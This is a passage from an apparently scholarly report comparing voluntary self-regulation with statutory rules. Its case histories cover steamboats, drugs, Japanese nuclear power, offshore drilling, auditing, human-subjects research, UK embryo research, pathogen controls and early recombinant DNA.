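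After the act, the inspectors reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in five years, compared with 1,571 in the five years before it. The earlier figure came from newspaper reports, and Mashaw considers it almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure is twice the true one, deaths fell by about 60% while traffic grew.

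Langlois and colleagues provide a better test, because they divide explosions by the distance passengers and crew travelled. Explosions per person-mile had been falling since the 1820s, so they compared the rates after 1852 with a projection of the earlier trend, to avoid crediting the law with progress already under way. Their rates imply 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 130 on the projected trend. In 1853, the actual rate was less than a quarter of the projected one, but by 1860 it was more than half. The act seems to have brought forward improvements that would have come more slowly without it.

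The law may not have been the only cause of the drop. In the years just before 1852, more boats adopted a better water gauge and the doctor pump, a separate steam-driven pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report, which explained the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the Institute's research may have mattered more than the regulation. However, they found no significant drop when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the turning point instead of 1852.

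Owners of boats that the act did not cover also asked for inspections, and some hired only licensed engineers although no law required them to.

### Medicines

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required honest labels but did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who first enforced the act, expected little conflict with manufacturers. He believed that offenders would change their practices once chemists had found and explained the violations (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*).

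A private scheme covered part of what the law left out. In 1905, the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine medicines that companies wanted to advertise to doctors. According to Fishbein's *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, the association's laboratory checked whether a product contained what its maker claimed. The council listed accepted products in an annual book, and the association's journals refused advertisements for products that fell short. Manufacturers paid nothing for the examination, so the council did not depend on fees from the firms it judged. *The History of Drug Regulation*, published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which later took over enforcement of the 1906 act, describes the scheme as a means of controlling a substantial part of the drug market.

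But the council's only real sanction was to refuse approval and advertising. A company that could sell a drug without them could ignore the council. The association investigated the secret remedies that companies sold directly to the public, but it could only publish what it found. Fishbein, who edited its journal, thought a proposed new law might give consumers the protection they needed.

That law had been before Congress since 1933. The FDA supported it with an exhibition of legal but dangerous or worthless products, which a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. According to FDA's *Part II*, the exhibits included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, counts five years and one day from the first bill to the final legislative step. He writes that there was seldom reason to doubt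 that some law would pass. Its few committed supporters were fighting to keep the provisions they thought essential.

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had previously taken safely as tablets or powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as an antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The company sent out 633 shipments without submitting the product to the American Medical Association's council.

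On 11 October, doctors in Oklahoma told the AMA that patients were dying. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison and issued a public warning. The FDA then sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. It could legally seize them because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this product contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

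The AMA had the expertise to find the poison within days, but neither it nor the government had the power to make a company submit a drug before selling it. The elixir case therefore provides little evidence about how well the council judged the drugs it did examine.

In mid-November, both houses of Congress asked for a report on the deaths, and the Secretary of Agriculture submitted *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938). President Roosevelt signed the new act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, authorised factory inspections, and allowed the FDA to seek court injunctions. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a medical history of the poisonings, describes a change in the FDA's role from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

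The AMA's council continued its private scheme of drug review after the 1938 act, until 1955. It judged companies' claims that their products worked, which the act did not require them to prove to the FDA.

The sedative thalidomide tested the 1938 floor. West Germany and Britain had no law requiring proof of safety before sale, and the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries where companies sold it. In the United States, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, repeatedly returned the thalidomide application as incomplete, which restarted that period each time. Ballentine credits the 1938 act with saving the country from a greater tragedy than the elixir, but the outcome also depended on Kelsey's persistence. The act barely regulated drug trials, and the manufacturer had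 given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. Some American children were born with the same defects.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices and weak evidence that drugs worked. His bill was in trouble when news of thalidomide reached the American public in 1962, and Congress passed a version of it that October. The amendments replaced automatic clearance with FDA approval and set conditions for trials, including patient consent in most cases. The disaster also helped to pass a requirement for evidence that a drug was effective, although the problem with thalidomide was safety.

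The benefits of the 1962 floor are disputed. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half, and argued that patients lost more from missing out on new drugs than they gained from the removal of useless ones. But the number had begun to fall before 1962, so it is uncertain how much of the decline the law caused.

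### Nuclear power in Japan

Japanese nuclear operators needed a government licence, and regulators checked that reactors could withstand the accidents they were designed for. The legal requirements did not cover severe accidents, in which a reactor's defences fail and its fuel melts. In 1992, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission recommended that operators prepare for them voluntarily. The ministry responsible for nuclear power asked the companies for plans, and they completed most of the work over the next ten years.

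The plans dealt mainly with equipment failures and operator errors inside the plant and largely left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Under a 1990 design guideline, operators also did not have to consider a long loss of electrical power, because they could expect to restore it quickly.

Specific warnings preceded the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. In 2002, a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site. The plant's defences were designed for about 6 metres. The company asked an engineering society to study the method further and gave its calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011.

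Four days later, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. The tsunami itself killed many thousands along the coast. Few if any people have died from the radiation, but the evacuation contributed to many deaths among elderly people and hospital patients.

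The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident called it man-made in its 2012 report. The commission found that operators had resisted binding severe-accident rules partly because they feared that new requirements would shut down running reactors and help opponents in court. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the operators' expertise, which the commission described as regulatory capture.

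In June 2012, Japan's parliament created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and made severe-accident measures a legal requirement. The authority's standards, which took effect in July 2013, applied to old reactors as well as new ones and covered backup power, mobile pumps and protection against larger tsunamis. Under the voluntary system, a company that found a new hazard could keep running its reactor while it studied the problem, but now it needed the authority's approval to restart.

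The authority has used this power. In 2020, a reactor at Sendai in southern Japan had to stop because its owner missed the deadline for an emergency control facility against terrorist attack. In 2024, the authority rejected an application for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. These decisions show that the authority enforces the statutory floor, but it is unclear how much the floor has reduced the risk of a meltdown, since most Japanese reactors stood idle for years after 2011.

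### Offshore drilling in the United States

Congress gave the federal government authority over offshore drilling in the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953. Agency regulations covered much of the equipment on a rig, but companies largely decided for themselves how to manage safety. In 1993, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a recommended practice for safety management systems. It advised companies to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment and procedures, train workers, investigate accidents and audit the whole system. The Minerals Management Service, which both regulated drilling and collected the government's revenue from oil leases, encouraged companies to follow the practice but did not require them to.

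In June 2009, the agency proposed to make four parts of the practice compulsory, after its accident reviews had pointed to failures in those areas. Companies objected, and BP wrote that September that the voluntary programmes had been very successful.

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the disaster, blamed weak regulation and management failures at BP and its contractors. It reported that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers in US waters was more than four times the rate in European waters. The commission also doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set reliable safety standards while lobbying for the industry. Besides stronger regulation, it recommended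 an industry safety institute modelled partly on the peer review that US nuclear operators use.

The agency's successor issued its rule in October 2010 and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. The rule made the whole recommended practice binding, not just the four parts proposed in 2009. It adopted the practice by reference, so the trade association's text became federal law even though the commission had questioned the association's role. Each company wrote its own safety programme and did not need the agency's approval before using it. At first, a company could choose its own qualified staff to audit the programme. A 2013 revision required an accredited outside auditor to lead the audit, though the company still selected and paid that auditor.

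Congress passed no new drilling-safety statute. The House approved a bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The agency could act within six months because the 1953 act already gave it the authority. An agency that makes a rule under a general power can also relax it without another vote in Congress.

Large blowouts are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the safety-management rule prevents them. Suppose a disaster on this scale would happen about once every 40 years without the rule. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a 69% chance of none in the next 15 years. By contrast, about 16 steamboat boilers exploded in 1852 on the western rivers alone, so a large change in risk became visible within a few years.

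### Auditors and investment banks

The harms in finance are monetary, but the checks have much the same structure as those on a dangerous plant. Investors rely on an auditor to examine a company's accounts, and the company pays the auditor. US law has required public companies to have audits since the 1930s. In 1977, after congressional investigations raised the prospect of direct regulation, the accounting profession started a peer-review programme in which one audit firm examined another's quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, supervised the programme.

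The weakness of that arrangement became clear in 2000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, wanted special reviews of whether audit firms were independent of their clients. The profession's organisation told the board that it would not pay for them.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and losses through partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Deloitte & Touche had just reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, under the peer-review programme, and gave it a clean report shortly after the collapse. The oversight board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. Reform bills then stalled until June, when the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within five weeks, with three votes against it in the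 House and none in the Senate.

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. The board writes auditing standards, investigates violations and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Each year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least every three years. The SEC supervises the board, and companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so audit firms cannot cut its budget as they once could with peer review.

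DeFond and Lennox, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients seemed to get stricter audits from their new auditors. These findings are evidence that compulsory inspection removed some weak firms. Part of the evidence for their weakness came from the old peer reviews, so the peer review programme had detected some problems but had no power to force the firms out.

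In 2004, two years after Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC introduced voluntary supervision for investment banks. The five largest independent investment banks owned brokerage firms that had to meet federal capital rules, but no US agency supervised each banking group as a whole. European law was about to require such supervision of groups operating in Europe, and the SEC offered to provide it if a bank agreed. In return, the bank's brokerage could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed to cover losses. All five banks joined, and each could withdraw.

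Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with the Federal Reserve's support. The SEC's inspector general reported that September that Bear had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff had noticed warning signs, including Bear's heavy exposure to mortgages, but had not made it reduce the risk. The requirements were therefore too weak, and making them mandatory would not have saved Bear.

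Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. Within a week, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two large independent investment banks, became bank holding companies, which made Federal Reserve supervision compulsory for them under existing law. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the agency's voluntary supervision programme for investment banks on 26 September and said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

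In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress repealed the SEC's authority for a voluntary scheme of this kind. It also prevented large groups that had taken government rescue money from escaping the Federal Reserve's supervision simply by ceasing to own a bank once the crisis had passed.

### What a single case can show about cause

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug act, begins with the common scholarly view that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. This view is an alternative to the theory of regulatory capture.

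A detailed history can test part of this account by comparing the proposals made before the event with the law that followed. Congress was already close to passing a food and drug law before the elixir deaths, which sped up its passage and led Congress to strengthen the rules on new drugs. Before the offshore explosion, the agency had proposed making four elements of safety management compulsory, and afterward it made the whole practice compulsory. In both cases, the event probably affected when the rule came and how strict it was more than whether there would be one.

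Steamboat safety legislation resulted from earlier research and political pressure as well as the explosion of the *Moselle* in April 1838. Explosions on the *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor* had also alarmed the public, but neither led to a safety statute. By the time the *Moselle* exploded, Congress had the Franklin Institute's research, requests from two presidents and a bill that had passed the Senate.

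These industries were also selected because each had both a disaster and a binding rule, so they cannot show how often a disaster leads to no rule, or how often a legislature acts without a disaster. A disaster under voluntary control also does not prove that a statute would have prevented it. Boilers kept exploding after 1838 under a statute that let owners pay their own inspectors, and Bear Stearns collapsed while meeting the standards its government supervisor had set.

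## Case histories of research communities brought under statute

Researchers, like industries, have often written rules for dangerous or disputed work before a legislature did. Statutes later adopted many of these rules for experiments on people and for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens in the United States, and for research on human embryos in the United Kingdom. A scandal and a terrorist attack preceded the main American statutes. British embryo researchers wanted a law, though they had caused no disaster, because they feared Parliament would otherwise ban their work.

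### Experiments on people

Doctors had several codes of research ethics by the mid-1960s, but nobody checked whether researchers followed them. The American Medical Association adopted rules on human experiments in 1946. A year later, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg wrote a code that made voluntary consent essential, and the World Medical Association added the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Congress required consent in most drug trials in 1962, but according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, policymakers were wary of intruding on the relationship between doctor and patient.

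In early 1964, newspapers reported that researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. NIH had partly funded the work. In February 1966, the Public Health Service, the federal agency to which NIH belonged, made review by colleagues a condition of funding. The policy, reprinted in NIH's *Surgeon General's Directives*, required an investigator's "institutional associates" to judge the risks and benefits, the method of obtaining consent and the protection of the subjects' rights before the work began. Confrey explains in *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects* that a July revision extended the policy to virtually all the service's grants and made the institution receiving the money responsible for protecting the subjects.

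Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, had been collecting examples of unethical studies. When he described some of them at a conference in 1965, two doctors called a press conference the next day and accused him of "gross and irresponsible exaggeration", according to the American College of Surgeons (2022). One medical journal rejected his article before the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1966. The article's 22 examples came from prominent institutions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017). In one, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever, which doctors knew the drug could usually prevent.

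Beecher's article, famous as a turning point, appeared four months after the Public Health Service introduced its policy. Beecher did not call for a statute. He thought a conscientious investigator protected patients better than a consent form did, and he wanted journals to refuse unethically obtained results.

The 1966 policy covered institutions that received grants, but not the Public Health Service's own research. Since 1932, the service had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease did without treatment. Its doctors told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Researchers published the results in medical journals for decades. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained about the study in 1966 and again in 1968. In 1969, the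 service convened a panel of mostly doctors, and nearly all of them favoured continuing the study. Buxtun eventually gave the story to a journalist, and newspapers exposed the study in July 1972.

Tuskegee is evidence against relying on professional judgement alone, since many doctors knew the facts and few objected. It also fits the prediction that a profession will do little voluntarily about harm to people who cannot organise. The men were poor, and they could not campaign against the deception because they did not know about it.

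The Senate held hearings in 1973, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a permanent national board to regulate human experiments, but Congress enacted less than he proposed. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), which included the Public Health Service, was already turning its policy into regulations. DHEW (1973) invited comments on draft protections that November. In May 1974, six weeks before Congress acted, the department issued binding rules for the research it funded. *Research Implications*, a page by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says the 1974 regulations required consent both in studies the department funded and in those it carried out itself.

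The U.S. Congress's *National Research Act* (1974) gave the review system a statutory basis. Any organization applying for a grant or contract under the Public Health Service Act to study human subjects had to show that it had set up an institutional review board. The act also created a temporary commission to work out ethical principles. Exactly five of its eleven members had to have experience of research on human subjects, so researchers were represented but in the minority. The department had to publish each of the commission's recommendations and, within 180 days, either decide to act on it or publish its reasons for refusing. The commission's Belmont Report set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The department rewrote its regulations in 1981, and in 1991 more than a dozen federal agencies adopted their core provisions as the Common Rule.

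Under the Common Rule, a review board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The researcher submits a study plan and the consent form. The board asks whether the risks are as low as possible, the likely benefits justify them, and the choice of subjects is fair. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a rejection. Members may not vote on their own projects. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year and can stop them, while low-risk studies get a quicker review or none.

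Review boards rely mainly on what researchers tell them. In 2009, congressional investigators invented a medical device and a company to test it, and a commercial review board approved the fictitious trial. Two other boards rejected it. Federal officials can impose heavy sanctions for serious failures. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, they suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on human subjects for several days. But the number of injuries the boards prevent is hard to estimate, because nobody kept a comparable count before 1966.

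Much privately funded research remains outside the system because the U.S. Code's *Institutional Review Boards; Ethics Guidance Program* still requires a review board only of those applying for a federal grant, contract or cooperative agreement. The Food and Drug Administration separately requires board review for trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. A psychological experiment that a company runs on its website may fall outside both requirements. The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook in 2012, when the company altered the emotional content of the posts that about 689,000 users saw to find out whether the change affected their own posts.

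Congress knew about this gap in 1974, when it told the commission to study whether people in research outside the department's control needed protection and, if so, to propose a mechanism. The proposed *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would have applied the Common Rule to all human research regardless of who funded it, but it did not become law. In 2002, Maryland passed such a requirement for research in the state. A general duty is harder to draft than a funding condition, because it must distinguish research from market surveys, journalism and ordinary product testing.

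### Embryo research in Britain

The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe developed in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The Medical Research Council, the main public funder of British medical research, refused to support them in 1971, partly because it doubted the method was safe for the resulting children. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978. In 1982, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy.

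The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health and Social Security, 1984) proposed a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research. Under its proposals, researchers could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. Around then the primitive streak appears, the first visible sign of the body's future axis, and after this an embryo rarely divides into twins. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence or explained how it had affected the recommendations.

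The main medical and scientific bodies welcomed the report, but most speakers in Parliament's first debates, in October and November 1984, opposed any research on embryos. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, found a Medical Research Council memo from the week after the October debate in the House of Lords. It recorded a proposal to set up interim voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. According to the memo, the minister responsible for health was worried about calls for a moratorium and was thought to want voluntary self-regulation "instituted urgently".

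Economists usually have to infer a motive to forestall legislation from what firms do, but in this case a document written at the time records it. The researchers were threatened with a ban, but they were willing to accept a statute that licensed their work. This does not fit a simple model in which an industry always prefers no law, because a group that expects a hostile law may prefer a moderate one to continued uncertainty.

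In December 1984, the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess a human embryo except to help a particular woman become pregnant. The Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. Scientists whose projects would have become illegal wrote to newspapers, briefed MPs and helped to draft amendments. According to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, a report of a talk by one of those scientists, Peter Braude, opponents made long speeches until the bill ran out of time. The bill had a large majority but no government time, so parliamentary procedure may have saved embryo research that year.

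The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. According to AIM25's archive record, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, centres applied for a licence to treat patients or to carry out a specific research project, and members of the authority normally visited before it decided. The authority had no legal power to close a centre that ignored it. The government kept its distance, and when an MP asked about the authority's first annual report, a minister replied only that his department had "noted with interest" the contents (Hansard, 1986).

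The scientists also changed their case for research, arguing that it would let doctors test an IVF embryo for a serious inherited disease before placing it in the womb, a technique now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis. A poll in April 1985 found 32% support for embryo research, which rose to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Powell approved of the test but not of the research needed to develop it, and he challenged scientists to name the projects his bill would stop. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure helped produce the surge of work on embryo testing that began in 1986. Researchers had shown the principle in rabbits in 1968 but had done little to apply it to people before then. The timing fits the argument, but new ways of analysing tiny amounts of DNA arrived at about the same time.

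In a government consultation that began in December 1986, 70% of responses supported a statutory licensing body like the one Warnock had proposed. The government published a policy paper in 1987, and the voluntary body renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority while it waited for legislation. The government's bill let MPs choose between a clause that permitted embryo research and one that banned it. Five days before the Commons vote in April 1990, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. MPs voted for research by 364 to 193.

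Braude and Robert Winston, who led the Hammersmith team, credited that announcement with changing opinion, though both had campaigned for research. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in embryo-testing clinics, instead describes the proposed regulator as crucial because it offered a way to hold scientists publicly accountable. Five years of voluntary licensing may have made the promise of accountability easier to believe, but no one can separate its effect from the campaign's.

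The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It also set the limit for keeping or using an embryo at 14 days, or earlier if the primitive streak had appeared. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over the voluntary body's basic procedure of application, inspection and licensing. Its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and doctors and embryo researchers must be a minority of the other members. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia article *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* lists the maximum penalty as ten years in prison. The licence conditions took effect in August 1991. Unlike the American rules, they apply to private clinics and privately funded laboratories.

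For its first 25 years, the 14-day limit restricted researchers very little, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Two teams first came close in 2016. The licensing system has also covered new methods without a new act. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* describes how a London scientist applied in 2015 to edit the genes of embryos in research, and the authority could consider the application under the existing law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, credits the act with more than 35 years of successful regulation but wants the government to update it, because science is reaching the act's limits.

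### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier to laboratories. No law prohibited him from acquiring them. The supplier itself required customers to run an established laboratory, but Harris evaded this rule with a forged letterhead. When he telephoned to complain that the vials were late, what he told staff about his plans made them suspicious, and they alerted the CDC. Police later found the unopened vials in his car, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

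Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that a federal review then found restrictions on dangerous plant and animal pathogens but no equivalent for human ones. Morse was a CDC official and co-chaired the committee that designed the remedy, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge of it. Congress put the committee's proposal into an antiterrorism act in April 1996. From April 1997, anyone sending or receiving a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, had to register with the CDC. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment on the draft rule, and the CDC adopted many of their suggestions. The rule also incorporated by reference a laboratory safety manual that the CDC and NIH had published as guidance, which made the manual binding.

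The 1996 act covered transfers but not possession, so someone who had held anthrax for years without shipping it did not have to register. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, killing five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

Congress closed the gap within nine months. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing select agents. It also set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing any biological agent without a peaceful justification. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register their possession and use of listed agents, as well as transfers, and to admit federal inspectors. Individuals need a security check before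 handling the agents. By the end of 2012, the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved over 13,000 people.

The legislation was poorly suited to the threat investigators later described. The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory and that a scientist who worked there had sent the letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later said the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, an authorised insider carried out the attack, and registration would not have excluded him. A 2010 presidential order led to stricter rules for 13 of the most dangerous agents, including continuing checks on the people who handle them.

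Laboratories reported 727 losses or releases and no thefts between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed only one loss in transit among 3,412 transfers. These figures are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the law worked, because no comparable count exists from before it and neither Harris nor the FBI's suspect broke into a laboratory. The system also depends on laboratories knowing what they hold. In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade, believing it had killed the spores.

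The costs are easier to see, although hard to attribute. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research papers on two select agents with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding:

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
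|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

After dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure to remove the general rise in research costs, Dias and colleagues found that the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. But biodefence funding grew rapidly after 2001, and a field that expands so fast may produce less per dollar even without new rules. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories also became more expensive. The number of papers on both agents increased, and more organisations worked together. However, more researchers left the field than in the comparison group, and some kinds of anthrax research with foreign partners declined.

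In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Some laboratories reportedly destroyed their collections instead of registering them, but nobody knows how many. Researchers also feared prosecution, and Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described the alarm that the first criminal cases caused. Even so, 93% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

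Some of the burden came from applying the same controls to pathogens that differed greatly in danger. *Trimming tiers* reports that the list grew from 46 entries in the 1990s (Morse counts 42) to 79 by 2008. The government later shortened it and concentrated the strictest controls on the worst agents. Casadevall and Relman, two microbiologists whom Morse cites, object that someone with modest training can collect many listed bacteria from nature. They consider the controls most useful for organisms that no longer circulate, such as smallpox. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the rules cover whole viral genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences, and that companies that make DNA screen for these sequences largely under voluntary rules.

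### Committee, licence and register

| | US review board | UK embryo licence | US select-agent register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal research money, and those testing products for the Food and Drug Administration | Anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body | Anyone who holds a listed agent, with some exemptions |
| Who decides | A committee that the institution sets up or hires | A national authority on which professionals are a minority | Federal agencies, after a security check |
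| What they judge | Risk, consent and fairness in each study | The purpose and methods of each project | Mainly the people, the building and its security |
| Main sanctions | Loss of funding or rejection of the data | Loss of the licence, or prison | Loss of registration, fines or prison |

Local committees can handle the widest range of work. Thousands of boards can examine far more studies than a national authority could, and their members often understand the field. But the members also share the field's assumptions and may depend on income from it. Requiring each board to include a non-scientist and an outsider only partly corrects this, because the other members can easily outvote one or two people.

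A national licence suits a field in which a few centres do the work and the public disagrees about whether they should do it at all. The authority can compare applications and apply the same limit to everyone. But its power depends on how the law defines an embryo. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and it is unclear when such a structure should count as an embryo under an act that Parliament wrote in 1990. Changing the 14-day limit would require another vote in Parliament, which protects the compromise but makes it slow to revise.

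A register works best when the danger comes from a physical thing that someone can count and lock up. The government can use it to find out who has anthrax, but it is little help in judging whether an experiment is wise. Agencies can add to the list of regulated materials without a new statute, though not always quickly. They added the SARS virus in 2013, a decade after the outbreak.

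## Case histories of fields in which self-regulation lasted

In every field described so far, a legislature or agency eventually imposed a binding rule. Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, commercial DNA synthesis and American nuclear plant operation also alarmed the public, but researchers or firms continued to set much of their own safety practice. That practice was more or less voluntary depending on who could withhold money, a licence or insurance from those who ignored it.

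### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the bacterium could escape and spread the tumour genes, so he postponed the experiment.

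In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories could not punish anyone, but researchers seem to have respected the moratorium. Few laboratories had the technique, so a breach would have been hard to hide, and the signatories promised a meeting within months to decide what to do next.

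About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to lift the moratorium for most experiments and to match the precautions to the estimated danger. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, mainly weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Several prominent participants opposed any rules. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that anyone their organisms hurt could sue them, and that outsiders might regulate the field if the scientists did not. The next morning, nearly everyone voted for the conference statement. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

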